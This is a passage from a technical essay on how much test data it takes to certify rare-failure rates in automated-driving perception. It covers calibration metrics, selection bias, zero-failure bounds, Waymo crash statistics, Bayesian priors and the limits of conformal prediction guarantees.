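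$$|\pi_b - \hat\pi_b| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_b \ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}} + \frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b},$$

where $N_b$ is the number of calibration examples in the bin, $\hat\pi_b$ their observed accuracy and $\hat V_b = \hat\pi_b(1-\hat\pi_b)$ its variance. Take ten bins, $\alpha = 0.05$ and a bin with an observed accuracy of 0.95. With 1,000 boxes in the bin the margin is about 0.044, and with 10,000 it is about 0.010. A computer also stores softmax scores as one of finitely many numbers, but that doesn't help, because a useful margin requires each value to occur many times in the calibration data.

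Other researchers keep continuous scores and add an assumption or change the measure. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on calibration error that holds if accuracy never falls as the score rises or, more generally, does not swing up and down too much. It also gives a tighter bound without that assumption, but this requires adding a little random noise to each score, which hardly affected AUROC in the paper's tests. Even the tighter bound needs about ten million labelled examples to certify a calibration error of around 0.01, whereas the Cityscapes validation set has 500 images. Ordinary binned ECE was competitive with these methods on three of the paper's four synthetic test cases. On the fourth it stayed far from the true value even with more data, and no one can tell which kind of case applies to real data.

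Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, look for a measure that engineers can estimate from data and use for decisions. One candidate, the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated network, can be estimated but is a poor guide to decisions. Suppose three in four boxes are right, and the network scores right boxes at 0.749 and wrong ones at 0.751. A network that scored every box at 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated, and these scores are all within 0.001 of that. Yet a threshold of 0.75 accepts only the wrong boxes.

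They propose cutoff calibration error instead, which takes the largest gap over all score intervals $I$:

$$\sup_{I}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - f(X))\,\mathbb{1}\{f(X) \in I\}\bigr]\bigr|$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and $f(X)$ is the score. The intervals include all scores above the threshold, the interval that matters for selective prediction. With $n$ examples, the estimate is within $(20 + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)})/\sqrt{n}$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is about 0.02 with a million examples and 0.22 with 10,000. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) and *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) propose new measures.

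None of these measures would expose the fog example, where the calibration error really is zero.

### Choosing on the test data makes the score optimistic

Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a network, each with a true selective risk of 1%, and tests each on 1,000 accepted images. A typical version makes about 10 errors, but some make fewer by luck. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 makes fewer than five on average. If the team chooses that version, it reports a selective risk of about 0.5%, but the risk on new images is still 1%.

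An ordinary confidence limit does not fix this. A 95% upper limit should lie above the true error rate for at least 95 of every 100 test sets. With four errors in 1,000, the limit is 0.91%, which is below the true 1%. About 44% of the time, at least one of the 20 versions will make four errors or fewer, and a limit computed only for the best-scoring version will then be too low. Versions tested on the same images tend to share errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

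The same problem arises when a team tries many thresholds on one network and keeps the one with the lowest measured error. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models, gives a standard correction. For $K$ candidate thresholds fixed in advance and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, it computes an upper limit on each threshold's error rate that has at most a $\delta/K$ chance of being too low. All the limits then hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the team can choose any threshold whose limit is low enough. With 20 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, each limit needs 99.75% confidence, which raises the limit for five errors in 1,000 from 1.05% to about 1.5%.

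Another solution is to use separate data for each step. In their ImageNet experiment, Kumar and colleagues used 20,000 images to recalibrate the network, another 5,000 to choose the bins and the remaining 25,000 to measure the error.

Neither solution is readily available for a public benchmark. The correction needs $K$, and no one has counted how many networks, settings and thresholds researchers have tried on ImageNet or Cityscapes. The test images are also no longer new, because researchers have chosen which methods to develop further partly by how well they performed on those images.

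### Errors differ in cost, and missed objects have no score

The usual measures count every error alike, whatever it costs. Taylor and colleagues make the difference in cost explicit with a number $\lambda$, the number of false alarms an engineer would accept to avoid one missed object. Suppose a box has probability $p$ of containing a real object. Dropping it has an expected cost of $\lambda p$ and keeping it has an expected cost of $1-p$, so it is worth keeping when

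$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the system should keep every box with a probability of at least 1%. If the two are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. A plain error rate weights them equally, so a detector that avoids false alarms by missing pedestrians can score better.

Many measures do not count misses, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that calibration measures need a separate way to handle them. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, for example, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime street scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows the results for one detector, YOLOv8m.

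| | Clear day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| "Person" boxes that are right | 74% | 78% |
| People the detector finds | 54% | 32% |

The detector had a lower calibration error at night, and the boxes it drew around people were right slightly more often. But it missed more than two thirds of the people, and an engineer who looked only at the boxes would not have noticed.

Labelled test data can reveal misses only if the labels are complete. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* reports that the original labels in four widely used datasets omitted many objects. If both the annotator and the detector overlook a pedestrian, the benchmark records no error, and the measured miss rate is too low.

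### Don't large benchmarks predict performance anyway?

Researchers rely on benchmarks because the results often carry over to new data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a well-documented pattern called "accuracy on the line", in which models' accuracy on unfamiliar data tends to rise nearly linearly with their accuracy on familiar data. The five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested broadly fit this pattern, with accuracy measured as mean average precision (higher is better).

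| Detector | Clear day | Average over fog, rain, snow and night | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.509 | 25% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.501 | 25% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.437 | 27% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.450 | 20% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.192 | 31% |

The clear-weather results were a good basis for choosing between detectors, because only YOLOv8n and Faster R-CNN changed places in adverse weather. However, every score fell by between 20% and 31%, and the size of each drop could not be predicted from the clear-weather scores. Some of the drop may not be due to weather, since the adverse-weather images come from a different dataset.

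Even the ranking of models is not always reliable. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* notes that accuracy on the line fails on some benchmarks, and finds in its own tests that accuracy on the worst-served group of inputs, often the important one for safety, does not follow the line. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) shows that the measured gap between two models depends on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard cases, which may differ from the mix that matters. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced missed objects to specific parts of the detector and found that the responsible parts differed significantly between benchmark images and robots in use.

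A bad result can also refute a claim, such as a supplier's promise that at most 1 in 1,000 accepted boxes is wrong at night. A good result does not prove such a claim in the same way, because three things are missing:

- **A limit.** Sicking and colleagues require an acceptance criterion to name the relevant data, a measure of quality and a threshold value that decides whether the system passes. A leaderboard supplies the measure but no value that would be good enough for braking.
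- **A confidence level.** A selective risk of 0.1% looks the same in a results table whether it comes from 1,000 accepted boxes or a million, although the larger test supports a much tighter limit.
- **A population.** A confidence limit applies to the population from which the test images are a random sample. Benchmark designers usually select images for variety, not at random from the roads where a particular car will drive. Adding more images of the same kind gives a more precise estimate for the benchmark, but does not make it more like those roads.

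Engineers can supply all three for their own system. They would have to fix the network and the threshold first, then draw test data at random from the operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which the system is meant to work. An upper limit computed from those data would bound the error rate, but only for that system in those conditions.

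## How much test data would it take to show that failures are rare enough?

Engineers who draw test data for the braking system from its operational design domain must also decide how much to draw. To verify the failure rates that matter most in road safety, they often need more data than anyone can collect before the system is in use.

### The zero-failure bound

Let $p$ be the probability that the system fails on one independent unit, meaning a piece of recorded data that a statistical test may count as one independent draw. The chance that $n$ such units all pass is $(1-p)^n$. If the engineers see no failures and conclude that the failure rate is below $p$, a system whose true rate is $p$ or worse will fool them with probability at most $(1-p)^n$. To keep that probability at or below $d$, they need $(1-p)^n \le d$. Taking logarithms, and remembering that $\ln(1-p)$ is negative, gives

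$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln d}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/d)}{p}.$$

At $d = 0.05$ the numerator on the right is almost exactly 3, so the engineers need about $3/p$ units without a failure.

One failure doesn't rule out the claim, but it makes the test longer. If the plan allows up to $k$ failures, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} \le d,$$

and the table gives the smallest $n$ that satisfies it at $d = 0.05$.

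| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

The team has to choose a column before it starts testing. Suppose it plans for 2,995 units, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,742 units, hoping to see no more failures. A system that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Repairing the fault and continuing the count is worse, because the earlier passes came from the unrepaired version.

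A system that meets the requirement can also fail the test. If it fails on 1 unit in 2,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 units without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is still only 74%. A team that wants a good chance of passing needs either a system that fails far less often than the target rate or a longer test that allows some failures.

### Why a million frames are not a million tests

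A camera running at ten frames a second records three million frames in 83 hours. If every frame were an independent unit, a couple of weeks of ordinary driving could show a failure rate below 1 in a million frames.

But consecutive frames are nearly identical. A pedestrian who waits 20 seconds at a crossing appears in 200 frames, in the same coat and light, behind the same lamp post. If the network misses her in the first frame, it will probably miss her in most of the others. Other causes of failure, such as a low sun or dirt on the lens, can last for a whole drive.

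Take the extreme case, in which the frames of a drive either all pass or all fail. Those 83 hours might consist of 300 drives with 10,000 frames each. They then count as 300 units, and 300 drives without a failure show a rate below 1 in 100, as 300 unrelated photographs would. For milder cases, survey statisticians use an approximation. With $M$ drives of $m$ frames each, and a correlation $\rho$ between failures in two frames of the same drive, the effective number of units is about

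$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Mm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

A correlation of only 0.1 reduces the three million frames to about 3,000 independent units. Nobody can estimate $\rho$ from a test without failures, so the cautious choice is to count drives rather than frames. (A lidar study discussed below, in the context of changed operating conditions, counts both separately.) Even drives may be too small a unit if they all come from one car on one route in one dry week.

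Labelling errors also limit what a test can show. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect network would appear to fail about once in 1,000 units, and no amount of data would bring the upper limit on its failure rate below that. Engineers can correct this with little work by re-examining every apparent failure, because there are few of them. Failures hidden by incomplete labels, such as a pedestrian whom both the annotator and the network overlook, are harder to handle because engineers can find them only by rechecking the passes. A claim of 1 failure in a million therefore requires evidence that hidden failures are rarer than that, which a larger test with the same labelling method cannot provide.

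### The classic arguments against relying on tests

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of arithmetic to systems such as aircraft controls, where the usual requirement is a failure probability between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ for a mission of one to ten hours. At $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight, the average time between failures is ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies tested at the same time. A reliable estimate would require far more than one failure.

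They then considered whether engineers could test a program, repair it and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but waiting for the 23rd fault to appear would alone take about 340,000 years.

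*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini (1993) for a similar conclusion, that testing cannot confirm ultra-high dependability in software-based systems. It also points to a warning about this difficulty in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, which still highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level.

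Human drivers set a less demanding standard than aircraft. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the 2013 rate on American roads, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is roughly 2,700 times the hourly failure rate in Butler and Finelli's aircraft example. Showing that a system meets this standard would still take a very large number of test miles.

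| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The vehicles' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

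A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the safety of their vehicles by test-driving alone before release, and would also need simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies. Their figures are optimistic because they treated the human fatality rate as known and fixed, although it had changed since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

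*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes mileage estimates of this sort for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This has little effect on the estimate of 11 billion miles, which would involve about 99 deaths, and none on the 275 million, which come from the zero-failure bound. The error is much larger for vehicles that are far safer than human drivers. For vehicles 80% safer, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles, fewer than the 275 million a test needs even if nobody dies in it.

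### Waymo's 271 million miles

In 2016, Google's self-driving cars had the largest record, about 1.3 million miles. That project is now a separate company, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities. Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million rider-only miles (miles without a human driver) through March 2026. Its next update raised the total to 271.3 million through June, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

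| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo takes its human benchmarks from police-reported crashes in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It raises the any-injury benchmark to allow for the roughly one in three injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police. It doesn't correct the other two benchmarks this way, so they probably understate the human crash rate.

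The published reduction in serious-injury crashes implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo uses exact Poisson intervals, which suit small counts. For 3 crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95% interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles. The upper end is less than a sixth of the human benchmark rate.

The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with 169 expected. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so in some of these a human driver may have run into the back of a robotaxi.

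Independent figures are consistent with this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024 and found 64 crashes that a person would typically report to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Jacobs (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers, and that lower speeds generally make crashes less severe.

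Some critics mentioned in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing expensively equipped new vehicles with the average car on the road mostly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking. But in an insurance study of 25 million miles that Waymo cites, its vehicles had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain only a small part of the difference.

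Waymo has now done for injuries what Kalra and Paddock calculated would be feasible, helped by a much larger improvement than the 20% in their example and a fleet of thousands instead of a hundred. At more than 4 million miles a week, the fleet should have passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but that is enough to draw a conclusion about deaths only if there have been none. The Arizona news report *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and was fatally struck by another car. If this death is counted regardless of fault, as in Waymo's own counts, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also covers freeways and country roads, where Waymo has little or no record. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a separate analysis of deaths.

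### From the fleet to a component, a city or a new release

Waymo's crash rate is strong evidence about a whole system after deployment. The rate depends on several kinds of sensor, the planning software, the brakes, occasional remote assistance and the reactions of other road users. If the camera network misses a pedestrian, the lidar may still prevent a collision. Crashes also happen when perception works perfectly. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 serious crashes and found three in which a passenger had opened a door into someone's path. Two of those three were among the seven crashes with significant injuries. Nobody can calculate from the crash rate what share of pedestrians the camera network misses, and a competitor using similar cameras could not assume the same rate for its own vehicles.

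Evidence about rare outcomes has to be collected almost from scratch in each new city. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in its first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, where about 1.9 would be expected at the human benchmark rate. A fleet that crashed at that rate would have had a 15% chance of having none. To rule out the human rate at the 5% level, Waymo would need about 13.6 million miles there without such a crash. Differences in more common outcomes can be detected sooner, and the reductions in airbag and injury crashes in Atlanta were already statistically significant after 5.4 million miles. None of the five cities has much snow, so more driving in them would provide no evidence about safety in Minneapolis in January.

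New software raises the same difficulty, even on familiar streets. Waymo's main figures pool all its releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. At the fleet's present mileage, about four weeks without a serious-injury crash would be enough to show that a new release has a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers. Showing that its rate is no higher than its predecessors', about 0.011 per million miles, would take some 270 million miles without such a crash, or well over a year. Developers will usually have replaced the release by then, and the public bears the risk in the meantime.

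Waymo uses a safety case and other tests, not these figures, to decide whether to approve a release. It later uses the crash record to check that process. Good results in one city make it more plausible that the same process will work in the next. This inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on how similar the cities and releases are, which crash counts alone cannot establish.

### What a Bayesian argument has to bring with it

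Bayesian methods make this kind of inference explicit. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate based on the evidence available before the test, and update it with the test results. Good prior evidence can make a short test sufficient, which is the main reply to the classic arguments.

A prior based on almost no evidence does not help much. If the engineers start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the expected failure rate after $n$ passes is $1/(n+2)$, and the probability that the next $n$ units also all pass is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, or about one half. Under this prior, a braking system that has handled 1,000 pedestrian encounters without a failure has only about an even chance of handling the next 1,000 without one.

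A more informative prior might have the density $b(1-p)^{b-1}$, which favours low failure rates more strongly as $b$ grows. After $n$ passes, the probability that the rate still exceeds a limit $p_0$ is

$$\mathbb{P}(p > p_0 \mid n \text{ passes}) = (1-p_0)^{\,b+n}.$$

This is the zero-failure bound with $b+n$ in place of $n$, so the prior is equivalent to $b$ passes. If the target is 1 in a million and the team can run 30,000 independent tests, the prior has to be equivalent to about 2.97 million more passes. The total evidence required is the same as before, but 99% of it now has to come from sources other than testing.

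Tests are good at exposing frequent faults, but the prior also has to exclude faults that are too rare for the test to find and still too common for the target. Suppose the target is one failure in a million units. A team is 90% sure that its system fails once in ten million, and gives a 10% chance to a hidden fault that would make it fail once in 10,000. After 30,000 units without a failure, the team can be 99.4% sure that the fault is absent. But if the fault would cause only one failure in 100,000 units, which is still ten times the target rate, the same test result raises the team's confidence only from 90% to 92%.

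Some of that evidence can come from the system's design. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* how BMW obtained approval for a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They use the term "approval trap" for trying to prove safety by road testing a finished vehicle, and prefer to measure the parts and combine the results.

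Their simplified example has three sensors, a camera, a lidar and a radar, and the car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Starting from the uniform prior, their estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that two or more miss the same pedestrian is

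$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Testing the combined system as a single unit would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

The calculation reduces the amount of testing needed only if the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues assume this only for a first analysis, because the three sensors work on different physical principles, and their framework includes a separate step for dependent performance. Suppose that in 1 encounter in 10,000 a parked van hides the pedestrian from all three sensors until it is too late to stop. The failure probability is then about ten times the estimate. The 1,000 encounters could not rule this out, because even with no joint misses they would only limit the joint miss rate to about 3 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli similarly argued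 that, at very low failure rates, no practical experiment can justify the assumption that redundant programs written by separate teams fail independently. BMW's engineers would need about 300,000 independent encounters without a joint miss to show directly that joint misses are rarer than 1 in 100,000.

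## What exactly does conformal prediction guarantee?

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels rather than a single best label, and makes the set large enough to contain the true label with a probability that the engineers choose, such as 90%. This probability is called the coverage. The guarantee is distribution-free and holds for any network, good or bad. The proof is short, but people often misunderstand what the 90% averages over.

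*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) traces conformal prediction to work from 1999, and split conformal prediction, the version now in common use, to 2002.

### From scores to prediction sets

Split conformal prediction has four steps.

1. Train the network, then choose a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, a number that is high when label $y$ fits image $x$ badly. A simple choice is one minus the softmax probability of $y$.
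2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the $n$ images in a held-out calibration set.
3. Choose $\alpha$, the share of prediction sets that may omit the true label. Sort the $n$ scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For each new image, output every label that scores at or below the threshold:

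$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}$$

Suppose the engineers of the braking system have 99 calibration images, each from a different drive and with one labelled box, and choose $\alpha = 0.1$. Then $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the set contains every label with a softmax probability of at least 0.07. The box in the earlier example had probabilities of 0.84 for pedestrian, 0.11 for cyclist and 0.04 for static object, so its set is {pedestrian, cyclist}.

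A better network might have a threshold of 0.60, so that only labels with a probability of at least 0.40 enter the set. The same box then gets {pedestrian}. A blurred box with probabilities of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27 gets an empty set, which counts against coverage because it omits the true label.

The calibration images must be new to the network. A network usually fits its training images better than new ones, so training images get lower scores, and a threshold based on them would be too low. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score the most important decision in practice. Any score gives the promised coverage, but a poor one gives needlessly large sets.

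### Why coverage is at least 1 − α

Let $S_1, \dots, S_{99}$ be the calibration scores and $S_{100}$ the score of the new image's true label. In operation nobody knows $S_{100}$, but the prediction set contains the true label exactly when $S_{100} \le \hat q$.

If the 100 images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them does not change their joint distribution, then so are their 100 scores. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100 (largest). It is at or below the 90th smallest of the other 99 exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100.

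The same argument for any $n$ gives

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{P}\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) = \frac{k}{n+1} \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, so the lower limit holds with or without them, but the upper limit requires that there are none. With 100 calibration images, using $n$ instead of $n+1$ in the formula for $k$ would select the 90th smallest score and give a coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the method takes the 91st.

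This probability averages over the random draw of both the 99 calibration images and the new image. If many teams each collected their own 99 images, set their own threshold and tried it on one new image, about 90% of the teams would get a set that contains the true label. But a manufacturer has only one calibration set, and if it happens to produce a threshold that is too low, the car uses that threshold for every image.

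### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

Once the calibration set is fixed, coverage is a fixed but unknown number that may differ from 90%. Each calibration score can be converted to the fraction of all possible new images whose true label scores no higher. If the scores are continuous and the images are independent draws, these fractions are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With 99 calibration images and the 90th smallest score as the threshold, coverage equals the 90th smallest fraction. It follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03. With 999 images and the 900th smallest score, it follows Beta(900, 100), whose standard deviation is about 0.009.

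| | 99 images | 999 images |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Calibration sets with coverage below 90% | 46% | 49% |
| Calibration sets with coverage below 85% | 6% | practically none |
| Coverage that 95% of calibration sets reach | 84.7% | 88.4% |

Nearly half of all calibration sets of either size give less than the target coverage, but the shortfalls are smaller with more data.

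Vovk proved a simple limit of this kind. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of sets that omit the true label is at most

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this guarantees coverage of 77.7% with 99 images and 86.1% with 999. Vovk calls the formula somewhat crude and gives an exact version, which yields the figures in the last row of the table. Both versions require independent draws, whereas the average guarantee requires only exchangeable ones.

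*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) argues that users often overlook this spread. The average guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, so a hospital might conclude that a handful of images is enough. The researchers calibrated a classifier of nine tissue types many times with a target of 90%. With ten calibration images, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, and this stopped happening only at 200 images. Theory predicts almost the same figure for ten images. The threshold is then the largest score, so coverage falls below 85% when all ten scores are in the lowest 85% of the score distribution, which has a probability of $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%.

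Kladny and colleagues therefore prefer a guarantee for the particular calibration set used, although they note that it is not very informative unless that set is large. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) prefer the same kind of guarantee for aircraft design, where data for some regions of a wing or fuselage are scarce. Their method starts with a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then raises the threshold until coverage reaches that minimum with the chosen confidence.

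If the engineers with 99 images want coverage of at least 90% for 95 of every 100 calibration sets they might have drawn, they have to use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. This raises the average coverage to 95% and makes the prediction sets larger. With 999 images, they need the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th, so the average rises only to 91.5%.

Vovk showed how to make this adjustment in 2012, and Angelopoulos and colleagues describe it too. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues mainly add a practical procedure and software for small calibration sets. This form of the guarantee is more useful for a car that engineers calibrate once and then sell.

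Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data by using all the labelled images for both training and calibration. For each new image and each possible label, it adds the pair to the data, retrains the network and checks whether the pair's score is unusually high. Retraining a large network for every label of every frame is infeasible while driving. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) reduces the work by first discarding unlikely labels with a conformal step that takes little compute, then refitting only a small classifier on a pretrained network. This adds about 30 milliseconds per image on ImageNet, and coverage varied less between calibration sets than with split methods.

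However, full conformal prediction has no general coverage guarantee for the particular dataset used. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some scores, with probability nearly $\alpha$, the data produce a threshold that gives no coverage. Their proof uses a contrived score, so the result shows a gap in the guarantee more than a likely failure.

### Rare omissions still need a lot of data

A coverage of 90% is far too low for braking. Suppose the engineers want at most 1 set in 10,000 to omit the true label, so that $\alpha = 0.0001$. The threshold is then the $k$-th smallest score, with $k = \lceil 0.9999\,(n+1) \rceil$. With $n = 5{,}000$ calibration images, $k$ is 5,001, but there are only 5,000 scores. The threshold is then infinite by convention (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*). Every set therefore contains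 every label, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the sets useless.

The smallest calibration set that gives a finite threshold has 9,999 images, because $k \le n$ requires $(n+1)\,\alpha \ge 1$. At that size the threshold is the highest score in the set, so one wrongly labelled image can push it so high that nearly every label passes.

Even with 9,999 images, the target is met only on average. The chance that all their scores fall in the lowest 99.99% is $0.9999^{9999}$, or 37%, and in those cases the true omission rate is above 1 in 10,000. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about 30,000 images, the same number that a failure-free test needs to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. This match is expected because, as Vovk points out, his guarantee closely resembles the error limit that engineers get by counting mistakes on held-out data. Conformal prediction turns labelled data into sets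 with known coverage, but it does not reduce the data needed for claims about rare events. Here too, the images have to be independent, so 30,000 frames from a few hundred drives would not be enough.

### An average can hide a dangerous condition

The basic guarantee is only marginal. Suppose 10% of the braking system's images are from night drives. A coverage of 95% by day and 45% at night gives

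$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90,$$

which meets the target. So would 100% by day and nothing at night.

Vovk measured a milder case with a spam filter. He calibrated it on 999 messages so that at most 5% of its prediction sets should omit the true label. Across eight random splits of the data, an average of 5.75% of sets omitted it, close to the target. The rate was 3.6% for ordinary email and 9.1% for spam.

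Engineers would prefer a conditional guarantee for every single image:

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x.$$

No useful method can provide this guarantee without assumptions about the data. Vovk's proof builds on a lemma from Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). Angelopoulos and colleagues give a shorter argument.

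Let $x$ be any image and $y$ any label, for example a sharp picture of a traffic cone and the label "pedestrian". Let $P$ be the true distribution of images and labels, under which this exact picture has probability zero. Let $P'$ be the same distribution, except that with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ it produces this exact picture with the label "pedestrian". Under $P'$ the picture always has that label, so a method with 90% coverage for every image under every distribution must include "pedestrian" in the picture's prediction set at least 90% of the time.

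But a calibration set of $n$ images drawn from $P'$ contains the special picture with a probability of at most $n\varepsilon$. Otherwise it looks exactly like a calibration set from $P$. The method must therefore produce nearly the same sets under $P$:

$$\mathbb{P}_P\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha-n\varepsilon$$

Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes, the probability is at least $1-\alpha$. The argument works for any label, so with three labels and $\alpha = 0.1$ the sets must contain at least 2.7 labels on average. Outputting all three labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise achieves this without a network. If the system predicts a distance instead of a label, its interval must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time. This applies to every distribution without repeated images, including simple and well-behaved ones. The finite number of possible digital images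 doesn't help in practice, because the same image would have to appear many times in the calibration set.

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, under which coverage must hold for every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of all images, however the group is defined. Ordinary conformal prediction meets this requirement if it is run at a coverage of $1 - \alpha\delta$. At most a share $\alpha\delta$ of all sets then omit the true label, so even if all the omissions fall in one group of size $\delta$, the omission rate in that group is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the required coverage is 99.9%, and the sets are correspondingly large. Barber and colleagues proved, for intervals around a predicted number, that no method can do essentially better, so requiring coverage for all possible groups is still too demanding, even when the groups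 are large.

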